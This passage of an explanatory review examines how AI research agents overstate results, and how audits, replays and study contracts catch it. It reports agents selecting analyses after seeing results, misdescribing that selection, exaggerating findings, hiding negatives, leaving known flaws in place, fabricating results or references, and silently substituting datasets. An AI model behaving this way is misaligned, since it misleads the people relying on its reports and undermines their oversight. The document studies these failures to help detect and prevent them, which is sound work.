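The results an agent leaves out also affect the meaning of those it reports. A gain of 0.8 points may be good evidence if the agent made one comparison, but it is almost worthless as evidence if the agent made ten and reported only the largest gain, even though the number is accurate in both cases.

### The best of ten useless ideas

Suppose an agent tries ten versions of a training schedule, and none of them has any effect. Accuracy still varies because each run starts from a different random seed. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

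false gain = 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.8 points

This takes no unusual luck. The best of ten runs beats the true average by more than half a point 82% of the time.

Significance tests have the same weakness. At the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive in twelve independent tests of useless ideas is:

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46

| Attempts with no real effect | Average false gain of the best run | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 | Corrected threshold |
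|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 points | 14% | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.6 points | 23% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.8 points | 40% | 0.005 |
| 12 | 0.8 points | 46% | 0.0042 |
| 50 | 1.1 points | 92% | 0.001 |

The last column gives the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. If an agent ran twelve tests and its best result has p = 0.031, the result looks significant by itself but misses the corrected threshold of 0.0042. Twelve tests of useless ideas produce at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower about 31% of the time.

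The correction is too strict if the tests overlap, for example when the agent compares all twelve versions with the same baseline run. There are then fewer than twelve separate chances of a false positive.

The simplest check in a computer experiment is to rerun the winner with new seeds. This removes the luck that made it the winner, so a version that is no better than the baseline should fall back to the baseline's average. With five new runs of the winner and five of the baseline, the standard error of the difference is about 0.3 points, small enough to cast doubt on many false gains. The agent should also tune the baseline as much as the new method. If it gives the new method ten attempts and the baseline one, only the new method benefits from selection.

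### Best efforts against a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares agents' gains with an outside standard. Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent human paper that the model has never seen. The first comparison is with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

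GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and their write-ups overstated the results. Owen and Bye's (2026) summary in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* describes the 15% as the models' best effort, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of GPU time. Choosing the best effort favours the agents, which strengthens the conclusion that they fell far short of the human method. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about the ability to invent one.

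When an agent achieves only a small share of the gain from a human method, its improvement can be hard to distinguish from luck. If the human method had raised accuracy by 5 points, 15% of that would be 0.75 points, about the same as the gain from the best of ten useless versions in the example above. Epoch's comparison shows how far the agents fell short of the human method, but a reader would need the individual runs to judge whether a gain that small was real.

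### Choosing the winner by its test score

Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation set) to choose between versions of a model, and keep the third (the test set) for one final measurement. If the test score influences the choice, it no longer gives a fair estimate of how the chosen model will do on new data.

*The more you automate, the less you see* examined whether two open-source systems, the template-free version of the AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory, follow this rule. Agent Laboratory starts with a literature review and ends with a report. The researchers invented a task so that the models could not recall it from training. The systems had to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

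The researchers tested for four pitfalls:

| Pitfall | Agent Laboratory | Template-free AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | No preference for easy ones, but 82% of its selections were the first four on the list | 47% of its choices were from the easiest of five levels when it saw earlier record scores, and 18% when it did not |
| Training on test data | Not found, but two of 20 runs quietly used a subset of the data or invented a new dataset | Not found, but five of 20 runs used a subset or an invented dataset |
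| Reporting only the flattering metric | No clear sign, but the choice depended on which metric came first in the prompt | No clear sign, but 16 of 40 runs used neither of the two requested metrics |
| Selecting after seeing test results | Found | Found |

To detect training on test data, the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label. A system that learned the true rule could then score only about 80% or 70%. Three of the AI Scientist's runs scored 100% and another scored 97%. In all four, it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller or invented dataset rather than training on the test set. The finished papers did not always disclose this replacement.

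In the metric test, the wrong labels lowered one of two equally valid scores more than the other. When the prompt listed the shape-based score first, Agent Laboratory reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten where it was less favorable. This is evidence against deliberate cherry-picking, but an arbitrary choice can still mislead a reader who doesn't know about the other score.

For the fourth pitfall, the researchers collected 20 projects from each system. Each project had five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. The researchers then reversed the test scores, so the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score. A system that ignored test results would have kept making the same choices.

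| Candidate chosen (200 trials per column) | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist, original scores | AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst validation score | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

When the scores were reversed, the AI Scientist chose the candidate with the worst validation score almost half the time. A system that repeatedly checks test scores and keeps the best-scoring candidate will overstate its results, even if each step seems sensible. The AI Scientist's choices are partly defensible, because a model that does well in validation and badly on the test may have a real fault.

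The bias arose because the scaffolds showed test results to the model that picked the winner, so it doesn't require intent to deceive. Both systems used models from 2025 or earlier, and the exact percentages probably don't apply to current agents. But a newer model could make the same mistake if its scaffold shows it the test scores during the search.

### What the logs add

The same researchers tested whether an LLM judge could find the four pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half with it and half without. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

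| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all four pitfalls | 51% | 74% |
| Faulty projects it caught | 47% | 78% |
| Clean projects it wrongly flagged | 44% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts, selection after seeing results | 53.5% | 70% |
| Cases of such selection it caught | 32% | 67% |

When the judge saw only the paper, it did no better than chance. This is expected for selection, because a paper about the winning run contains no evidence of the others. Access to the logs more than doubled the share of selection cases the judge caught, without adding many false alarms.

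Even when the judge is given the logs, its flags are only a reason to look more closely. Half of the test projects were faulty, but if only one in ten were, more than three quarters of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers also inserted some faults by hand, including the data leaks, because the systems rarely or never produced them. They changed the code and logs to match, and such faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

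### Replaying the agent to measure its selection

Counting the attempts can miss choices the agent made after looking at the data. Suppose an agent studies the effect of a minimum wage on jobs. It plots the data, sees a larger change among teenagers than among adults, and tests only the teenagers. The log contains one test, but the agent used the data to choose it, so the p-value is too low.

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) measured how much this matters in 100 simulated trials of an employment programme, each with 2,000 participants. The programme had no effect on any of the nine outcomes in the data, such as earnings and health, each measured after six and twelve months. The prompt let the agents explore the data freely and asked for one "compelling, defensible finding".

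| Agent | Datasets with a significant headline result, although every effect was zero |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |

The statistical tests worked. On new data with no effect, programs that GPT-6-Luna had written gave a significant result 4% to 6% of the time, close to the intended 5%. The false findings came from using the same data to choose the analysis and to run the test.

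A person can't forget an analysis and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how strongly the result influenced the choice:

1. The agent completes its analysis. The researchers save its code and p-value.
2. They draw many smaller random samples from the same data and run the saved code on each. This is cheap because it needs no language model.
3. They sort the samples into a favourable group, where the p-value is at least as low as the original, and an unfavourable group with all the others.
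4. They start the agent afresh on samples from both groups, with the original prompt and no memory of earlier runs.
5. They count how often the agent chooses the original analysis again in each group.

If the agent chooses the analysis equally often in both groups, the result did not influence the choice and the p-value needs no correction. If it chooses the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value has to rise:

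corrected p = p × F / (p × F + (1 − p) × U)

Here F is the share of favourable samples on which the agent repeats its choice, and U is the share of unfavourable ones.

In one application, GPT-6-Luna studied whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state, using survey data from 46 countries. It tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest effect, at p = 0.0123. In the replays, it chose that analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable samples (15.8%) and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones (6.4%):

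corrected p = 0.0123 × 0.158 / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

The corrected value is about 2.4 times the original, a ratio Gunsilius and colleagues call the selection multiplier. The selected finding remained significant after the correction.

Readers would not have learned of the selection from the agent's own account. During the search, the agent described its extra tests as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but it then chose the outcome because that outcome had the clearest estimate.

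### Refusal in one setting, selection in another

Gunsilius and colleagues also gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs and asked for the "most statistically compelling finding". Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to choose on that basis, explaining that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". Its selection multiplier was almost exactly 1, so the result did not measurably influence its choice.

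GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result every time it analysed data from a workplace wellness trial. The researchers had shuffled who received the programme in each of the 34 datasets, so there was no effect to find.

These two results differ in model, data and prompt at once, so they cannot by themselves explain why one agent refused and the other did not. Other comparisons help, including some in which the researchers changed only the model:

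- Sonnet's refusal does not mean that it always resists selection, since it reported false findings in 74% of the simulated employment trials.
- Recognising the famous study probably does not explain the refusal. Sonnet mentioned the original paper in 18.7% of its logs, but its multiplier stayed close to 1 when the researchers disguised the data.
- The model matters. With the same minimum-wage prompt, three GPT models had multipliers between 1.7 and 2.0.
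- The amount of freedom probably matters too. GPT-6-Luna's multiplier was 1.7 on the minimum-wage data, where the prompt fixed the question and the general method. In the employment trials, where it could choose between 18 outcome measures, the median was 19.

The wording of the request may also have affected whether Sonnet complied. Sonnet refused a request for the "most statistically compelling" result, which is easy to recognise as an invitation to p-hack (search for an analysis that gives a significant result). It often went along with a request for a "compelling, defensible finding", which sounds like ordinary research. Nobody has tested both wordings on the same data.

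Selection can also occur in work that looks competent. In the minimum-wage replays, GPT-6-Luna could measure employment in several ways, such as with or without managers. It chose a given measure at least twice as often when it produced the lowest p-value. Yet an AI reviewer judged 98.5% of its analyses methodologically sound. Each analysis was defensible by itself, so a reviewer who saw only the final one would have had little to object to.

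Some biases are weaker in newer models. When the researchers told agents to adopt a view for or against immigration, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often produced results that fitted its assigned view. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna never produced significant results that fitted theirs. GPT-6-Luna still selected for significance, so passing a test for political bias is weak evidence that an agent reports its analyses fairly.

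### Why the agent's own correction is not enough

Agents often adjust for the number of tests they have run. In the employment trials, GPT-6.1-Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings for multiple testing, typically counting more than 300 tests. GPT-6-Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings.

But depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant finding gave the corrected p-value in their opening. When the agents returned their one compelling finding, they never gave the corrected p-value. Readers should therefore search the whole report for a correction before relying on its first paragraph.

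The agents' count of tests is also unreliable. On the minimum-wage data, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On other samples from the same data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. If it had stopped after six tests, the same correction would have given about 0.16. At least a quarter of its replays also ended with an analysis that was not among the original 26, so the list left out analyses it might have reported. Replay gave a corrected p-value of 0.053, because it adjusted only for how strongly the result had influenced the choice of that analysis.

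### Genuine numbers, favourable days

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in everyday use at Meta. The company's agent helps staff with A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to random groups of users. According to the paper, the language model chooses which procedures to run but calculates nothing itself. Ordinary code produces every number in the tables and figures of the agent's formal reports, and each table and figure links to its source.

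These safeguards protect against invented and misattributed numbers, but they did not stop the agent from suggesting p-hacking. In some sessions, it recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Some users requested p-hacking more or less openly, for instance by asking whether any seven-day period was significant. In a four-week test with no effect, checking each of the four separate weeks gives about a 19% chance of a false positive if the weeks are independent. Checking overlapping periods as well raises that chance.

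Daley and colleagues' report is evidence that the problem occurs outside experiments, but they do not say how many sessions were affected, so it is unclear how common the problem is. Meta now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or periods, exclusions made after seeing the data, and extensions of a running test. People may still explore freely to find a bug, but a decision to launch a product should use the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the test began.

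Agents do not always report results selectively, even under pressure to produce a paper. Those that Kirgis and colleagues studied reported comparisons that overturned their own draft claims.

### Choosing a remedy

Four remedies address different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | What it provides | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Run register | A list of every attempt, including failures | It cannot include analyses the agent would have tried if the data had looked different |
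| Analysis fixed in advance | A test that the results could not influence | The agent cannot change the test to follow up a surprise |
| Held-out data | A fair test of whatever the search found | It works only once, and leaves less data for the search |
| Replay | An estimate of how strongly the results influenced the choice | It can take hundreds of new agent runs |

The scaffold should keep the register automatically, since an agent that writes its own list may leave something out. The AI company Prime Intellect has published a ledger of every run, along with the agents' traces and notes, for a project in which agents try to train a small language model in fewer steps. It also retested the baseline, which a public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 steps, and found that it needed 3,290 under the company's own rules for accepting a result. Comparing new results with the old figure would have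 mixed the effect of the different rules with any change in performance.

An analysis plan fixed in advance should name the dataset, the metric, the number of seeds, the baseline and the point at which the agent will stop. A plan that says only "test whether the schedule improves accuracy" leaves the agent free to choose these later. Someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan. The AI Scientist, for example, often ignored the metrics it was supposed to use.

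Held-out data lets an agent try as many versions as it likes on the training and validation sets, then test the best version once on data it has never seen. The scaffold must keep the test scores hidden until that final test. If the agent looks at the result, changes the method and tests again, the test set becomes part of the search.

Replay is most useful when the dataset is fixed and the search has already happened. In the employment trials, it reduced GPT-6-Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to 5.1%, close to the intended level. On data from three published studies with no real effect, the rate fell from 97.1% to 5.9%.

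The correction also misses some real effects. When the employment programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time. The agent's finding remained significant after replay only 49.5% of the time. Setting aside half the data to test the agent's finding would detect the effect about as often, because a test with 79% power on all the data has about 50% power on half. The actual rate would be slightly lower, since an agent searching the first half would sometimes choose the wrong outcome. But setting data aside requires no replays, whereas the correction used 240 for each dataset.

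Replay also fails when an agent rarely makes the same choice twice. In 19 of 99 employment trials with no effect, none of the 640 replays repeated the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a correction. The method assumes that the agent describes its analysis accurately, that its code is correct, and that it selects in a similar way on smaller samples. It also assumes that nobody changed the prompt after seeing a result, because replaying the agent does not reproduce that person's decisions.

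For most machine-learning experiments, new runs take little enough compute that the reader can avoid these complications. The reader can use the register to count the versions the agent tried, and run new seeds on an untouched test set to measure how much of the gain remains. If the agent worked with a dataset that nobody can extend, such as a finished clinical trial, it should commit to an analysis or set data aside before it starts. If it did neither, the reader can fall back on replay.

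## What self-review and outside review catch

The agent often carries out the checks described so far itself, by reviewing its draft before submitting the report. In other cases, another model or a person reviews the work.

A reviewer who has only the manuscript can judge whether the argument is coherent. One who also has the code, logs and result files can check whether the text matches them. Rerunning the code also shows whether it still produces the reported numbers.

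An error that a reviewer catches may still reach the reader. In some scaffolds, the agent can submit its report whatever the review contains. In others, the agent has to answer each objection first. In still others, a program withholds the report until the agent has resolved the serious objections.

### Flaws that agents find and leave in place

AutoResearchEval, which Fei and colleagues released in August 2026, records how agents review their own work on 100 research tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, the agent received the state of knowledge and an unresolved problem, but not the paper's findings. Thirty tasks had a score to improve. The other 70 were open-ended, so the agent had no measure of its progress.

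Eight configurations, each pairing a model with a scaffold, attempted every task once. Six used Claude Code as the scaffold, running Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 or one of four Chinese models. The other two were GPT-5-mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI. The 800 trajectories averaged 92 steps. The agent's final assignment in each was to review its own report.

Experts read complete trajectories, wrote down every fault they saw and grouped the faults into 45 failure patterns, stopping when further reading added no new kinds. Three experts then labelled 50 trajectories independently and refined the definitions over five rounds. In the last round, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

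Labelling all 800 trajectories by hand would have cost too much, so an agent running Claude Opus 5 did it. This judge could open the files and rerun calculations. It had to support each fault it reported with a log line, file name or exact value, and a program sent vague analyses back. In a second pass, the judge matched the faults to the 45 patterns.

| Failure pattern | Share of the 800 trajectories |
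|---|---|
| The agent found a serious flaw in its self-review and did not fix it | 82.5% |
| It exaggerated its findings and concealed negative results | 78.1% |
| Its conclusion did not follow from its method and results | 77.5% |
| Its code differed from the method it described | 72.1% |
| Its self-review missed a critical flaw | 62.8% |
| It noted contrary evidence but ignored it in the conclusion | 60.8% |
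| It made claims that no code or log supports | 60.5% |

Invented results were less common and varied much more between models. Out of 100 trajectories each, the judge found them in 3 for Claude Opus 4.8, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, and 36 for Qwen3.7-max. Using a stronger model therefore seems to greatly reduce fabrication, but it does much less to make agents act on their own criticism.

One agent tested whether a simple, interpretable model could forecast a building's heating and cooling load as well as a deep network. It used real energy data, split them correctly by date and found that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network's R² was only 0.076, hardly better than always predicting the average, and the agent itself noted that such networks typically exceed 0.6. In its self-review, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore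 uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a one-line comparison with a forecast that repeats the last value, but it did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

In a similar case from a chemistry project, Claude Opus 4.8 compared a molecular model with a control that could only give a result of zero because of how the agent had set up the sampling. The agent acknowledged in its self-review that this made the comparison partly circular, but presented the contrast as robust in its conclusion. An automatic grader gave the result full marks.

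Fei and colleagues attribute this to how the scaffolds work. The self-review is more text from the same model, and nothing requires the agent to change the report in response.

The self-review is still useful, because the judge found only three trajectories, all borderline, in which an agent invented a flaw in sound work. A reader can therefore start with the self-review and treat any serious objection there as valid unless something in the report resolves it. But a mild or empty review is not reassuring. One agent left the placeholder "To be filled in Stage F" where its criticism belonged. Another made an error in a power calculation, then praised that calculation as the paper's strongest contribution.

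### How far to trust the 82.5%

The judge agreed fairly well with the experts on the 50 trajectories they had labelled (kappa 0.75) and found 81% of the patterns they had marked. When the same model read only the transcript, in a single call, its kappa was 0.53 and it found 64%. Access to the artifacts probably explains much of this gap, but the judge also had a detailed rubric and many steps to work through, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access.

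The agreement figures are averages over all 45 patterns. Fei and colleagues do not publish figures for individual patterns, and they are less confident in the patterns that require a judgment about the agent's reasoning. The pattern behind the 82.5% requires such a judgment, because the judge has to decide whether a flaw was serious and whether the agent dealt with it.

The judge may also have reported too many problems. It was prompted to find 25 to 40 separate issues in each trajectory. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that in the experts' sample, the experts found about 11 patterns per trajectory and the judge about 10. Across all 800 trajectories, the judge found an average of 16. The sample may have contained milder cases, but the judge could also have overcounted in the full set.

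Some categories are broader than their names suggest. In the published example of concealed negative results, an agent advertised a 9.8-fold improvement in an object detector whose average precision rose from 1.5% to 15%. The detector was unusable at both levels, but the agent had admitted that the absolute values were low. The 78.1% is therefore not the share of agents that hid an experiment, which helps reconcile it with the two projects in which Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden experiments.

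The study also has no human baseline. People, too, write abstracts that ignore their own limitations sections, but nobody has put human projects through the same judge. The study also can't separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, because each model ran in only one. The agents' own words clearly show that they leave known flaws in place, but the exact rate is uncertain.

### What a reader of the manuscript misses

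*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared reviewers with different access to the same work. In its test, ResearchArena, three agents each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated service, scored the papers using only the manuscripts. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files for integrity.

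| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, manuscript only (out of 10) | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with artifacts (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers looked clearly better than Codex's when judged on the manuscripts alone, and their average score matched that of human submissions to ICLR 2025 (5.42). But the researchers found mismatches between paper and artifacts in about six times as many of Claude Code's papers as of Codex's.

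The manuscript reviewer was also poor at distinguishing accepted human-written papers from rejected ones. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that ICLR had rejected. They interpreted its reviews as recommending acceptance for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones.

One of Kimi Code's papers, on privacy in compressed models, scored 5.30 on its manuscript. All three agents that could see its artifacts gave it zero, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work.

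Access to the artifacts did not always make reviews much stricter. Claude Code wrote a paper on compilers that claimed results from 87 test programs, while its files supported only 20. The manuscript reviewer gave it 5.60, and the agents with access to the files gave it 5.33, still well above Claude Code's average. The researchers caught the mismatch when they inspected the files.

The drop in scores is a weak measure of what access to the files adds, because the choice of reviewer affected scores more. Given the same papers and files, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence, because whether a reported number matches the result file is not a matter of judgment.

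The agents' scores for their own work were even less informative. ResearchArena had each agent rate its experiments and revise them if the score was too low. Kimi Code's self-rating rose in 91% of these revisions, by 2.2 points on average, yet 77% of its papers did not match their artifacts.

Other developers have also concluded that reading the manuscript alone is not enough. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that writes papers automatically, warns that current automated reviewers are not designed to detect fabricated content, so its developers combined human experts with a separate audit of the artifacts. *The more you automate, the less you see* had already found that a judge without access to the logs did no better than chance.

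Human reviewers often have access to code that they never open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had examined the code, and one said a human reviewer would not have done so. Another admitted to not reading all of the code, so this praise does not prove that every fault the AI reported was real.

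### Wrong values that agree in every file

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested which kind of check catches which kind of error, using 74 small scientific programs, each with a log, a result file and a short report. Dong made a faulty copy of each set. The report, result file and log contradicted one another in 49 copies, while the same wrong value appeared in all three in the other 25.

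A program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 contradictions but none of the 25 consistent errors. A language model that read each set four times caught 23 of the 25, with sound reasoning in 21 cases. It usually worked out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated 1 where the report gave 1,000. Rerunning the programs missed four faults, all in values so close to zero that the comparison treated the error as rounding.

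The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sets that were supposed to be correct. Eight of these objections identified real mistakes in Dong's materials, and four were wrong. The tracing program raised no false alarms.

These results suggest using the tracing program first, then either having a model read the code or rerunning the code. But the programs tested were short, and a model may not be able to work out the result of a large experiment. The model also missed the problems in all 20 data tables in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted, and in all 20 with duplicated rows.

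In a separate test on scientific code, Dong compared the model that wrote the code with an auditing model from another company. After eight readings, the outside model had flagged 73% of the faulty programs and 36% of the correct ones, while the model that wrote the code had flagged about 26% and 18%. This supports using an outside model, but the model that wrote the code was small, so the difference may reflect ability more than bias towards its own work.

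The instructions also strongly affected the rate of false alarms. When the task description covered the whole scientific problem instead of the one step each program was meant to implement, the outside auditor flagged 69% of the correct programs. Some of its objections were that the program did not solve the whole problem.

### Five drafts and forty objections

Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) set up a review with much more access and a fixed time for revision. The research agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, chose its own questions within the broad area of applying new technology to societal problems. It had to record its plans before running the experiments that relied on them, and provide a single command that regenerated the reported numbers, tables and figures.

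The reviewer was Claude Opus 5.5, from a different company. It worked on a copy of the draft and the records, reran the study, checked that the plans came before the results, and wrote numbered objections. Each review took 20 to 73 minutes. The agent then had two hours to respond and submit a final version.

The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in all five drafts but asked for major revisions to four of them. The agent accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 objections in full and the other 11 in part. Most of the serious objections concerned interpretation. In one draft, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another, the agent had tested a correction on data that needed little correcting, so the null result was largely predictable.

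Fujimura calls each complete project a "run" and numbers it. In run 018, the agent studied how to match wetlands with similar water patterns. It asked whether satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a place looks like from space, improve on public data about terrain, drainage and surface water. Its plan included a rule for when to qualify the claim, and null controls such as shuffling the embeddings so that they no longer belonged to the right places.

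The shuffled embeddings changed the results as much as the real ones did, so the agent had no grounds for crediting the real embeddings with an improvement. But the abstract of its draft presented the improvement without applying the rule.

When the reviewer reran the study, the regenerated paper was byte-for-byte identical to the draft, including the misleading abstract. Rerunning the study therefore did not expose the flaw, which the reviewer found only by comparing the abstract with the plan and the controls. The agent then rewrote its main result, stating that an improvement due to the embeddings "was not established".

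In the building-load case, too, the agent had all the information it needed and still wrote a misleading abstract. In run 018, an outside reviewer raised the problem and the agent had a set period to respond. Fujimura did not test the system without the reviewer or the response period, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The agent was also newer than those in AutoResearchEval.

The results have other limits. They cover only five projects, and nobody reviewed the final versions to check the changes. Because the reviewer reran the agent's own code, a mistake in that code would have produced the same wrong number again. Claude Opus 5.5, which had acted as reviewer, also drafted the paper about the system, under Fujimura's direction.

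Another model, GPT-6 Astra, criticised the agent's candidate questions before the main experiments. In a project on Swiss crops, it pointed out that using one classified map for both calibration and validation would hide the map's errors. The agent switched to farmers' own declarations, but a later reviewer objected that it was now using the same set of declarations for two purposes that should have been separate.

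Two more models read the final papers without the records. Like the first reviewer, they scored the papers higher for correctness than for novelty, generality and clarity. In 19 of their 20 reviews, they also judged the main answer partly predictable from the design. Reviewers may therefore need only the manuscript to judge whether a study was worth doing.

### Making an objection binding

In Fujimura's system, the agent still decided what to do about each objection. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a stricter arrangement called a study contract:

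1. Before the experiments start, a person approves the question, data, comparisons, metrics and decision rules, along with the widest claim that the study may make.
2. Software produces a list of the expected runs and stores a digital fingerprint of the approved plan. If anyone changes the plan later, the approval lapses.
3. The record has to account for every expected run. If the list contains 24 runs and 20 succeed, the other four remain on record, and retries do not count as new runs.
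4. A program compares each claim with the evidence that the contract requires. Without data from a second site, for example, the agent may report a benchmark result but not claim that it holds across sites.
5. Only a person can approve an exception or release the report. The agent can propose both.

The contract can also state how the agent may adapt, for instance when it may stop early. If the agent goes beyond these limits, it must get new approval or label the work as exploratory.

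Waks and Glocker argue that reviewers cannot detect some errors without the approved plan. For example, a study with no results for a second dataset is incomplete if the plan required that dataset, but not if the plan treated it as optional. The study's files would be the same in both cases, so even a perfect reviewer could not tell which applied without the plan.

To illustrate this, they made eight pairs of study files, each with a clean version and a faulty one, and showed the versions separately to 18 models without the contract. No model called a faulty version clean. In the 144 judgments on faulty versions, the models identified a defect in 104 and abstained in 32, and the other 8 failed for technical reasons.

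| Fault | Models that flagged it (of 18) |
|---|---|
| The approved and executed versions have different fingerprints | 18 |
| The compared methods had unequal budgets | 17 |
| The claim goes beyond the evidence | 17 |
| Files needed to reconstruct the study are missing from its file list | 17 |
| The executed work differs materially from what was approved | 16 |
| A result file does not match its recorded fingerprint | 16 |
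| The plan for splitting the data is missing | 2 |
| A required result file is missing | 1 |

A simple program with access to the contracts caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. The comparison favored the program because it also had the right rule for each fault, while the models were told to abstain if they lacked information. The test illustrates the argument about missing information, but it does not show that programs review better than models. It also shows that overclaiming can be visible without a contract.

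A contract might have stopped the draft abstract in run 018. If an approved contract had included the agent's rule about the null controls, written in a form that a program can check, a program could have blocked the claim as soon as the controls failed.

The arrangement is mostly untested. The step that blocks excessive claims exists only as a prototype, and Waks and Glocker have not measured whether contracts lead to better research. An agent might learn to propose narrow studies that pass easily. A contract also cannot make a badly chosen test informative, even if the agent follows it exactly.

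Some systems already use simpler gates. The brain-imaging platform in *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) stops the work if a serious objection is unresolved. In Dong's system, a failed automatic check sends the work back to the model that produced it, for up to three rounds of revision by default.

### Matching the reviewer to the error

If an agent has already written down a serious flaw, another reviewer adds little. The scaffold needs a rule that withholds the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim. Fei and colleagues suggest such a rule but have not tested it. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents responded to repeated criticism by narrowing their claims without strengthening their experiments, so the rule may make reports more honest without improving the research.

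For other errors, the evidence favours different arrangements:

| Error | Best-supported review | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A reported number contradicts the files | A program that traces numbers to their sources | Wrong values that agree in every file |
| The same wrong value appears in every file | A model that reads the code, or a rerun | Calculations too large to follow; mistakes in the code that a rerun repeats |
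| The code differs from the described method | A reviewer who compares the paper with the artifacts | Differences that the reviewer overlooks or excuses |
| The abstract ignores controls or contrary results | An outside reviewer with the plan and records, and a required response | Results that the agent never recorded |
| A planned run or analysis is missing | A list of expected runs that the agent cannot change | Analyses that nobody thought to plan |
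| The question is trivial or the design is weak | A manuscript review, preferably of the plan before the experiments start | Faults in the execution |

Execution was rarely the main problem in these studies. Engineering faults accounted for 7.9% of the patterns found in AutoResearchEval, and the reviewer reproduced the numbers in all of Fujimura's drafts. A reviewer with little time should therefore compare the abstract with the plan, the controls and the agent's self-review before rerunning anything.

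## Testing whether evidence changes an agent's conclusion

A report can match its files, include its failures and pass review even if the agent would have reached the same conclusion whatever the data showed. Such a report only repeats what the model already believed. To detect this, a reader has to look at the agent's prior belief (what it considers likely before it sees the result) and at belief revision (changing a stated hypothesis, or the probability it assigns to that hypothesis, because of a result).

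Bayes' rule gives the size of the change that a result justifies:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the hypothesis is true / probability of the result if it is false)

Suppose an agent thinks a new training schedule has an 80% chance of helping, or odds of 4 to 1. It then gets a result that is four times as likely if the schedule does not help as if it does. The odds should fall to 1 to 1, or 50%. An agent that stays at 80% has ignored the result, and one that drops to 5% has overreacted.

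Researchers measure revision in two main ways. One is to label the reasoning in a trajectory and look for places where a result changed a hypothesis. This works on any trajectory with written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be what produced the answer. The other is to change the evidence, run the agent again and see whether its answer changes. This tests directly whether the answer depends on the data, but researchers have to know how the answer should change.

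Researchers can also ask the model for probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses KL divergence to measure how far a model's probabilities are from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner.

### Labelling the reasoning in 626 trajectories

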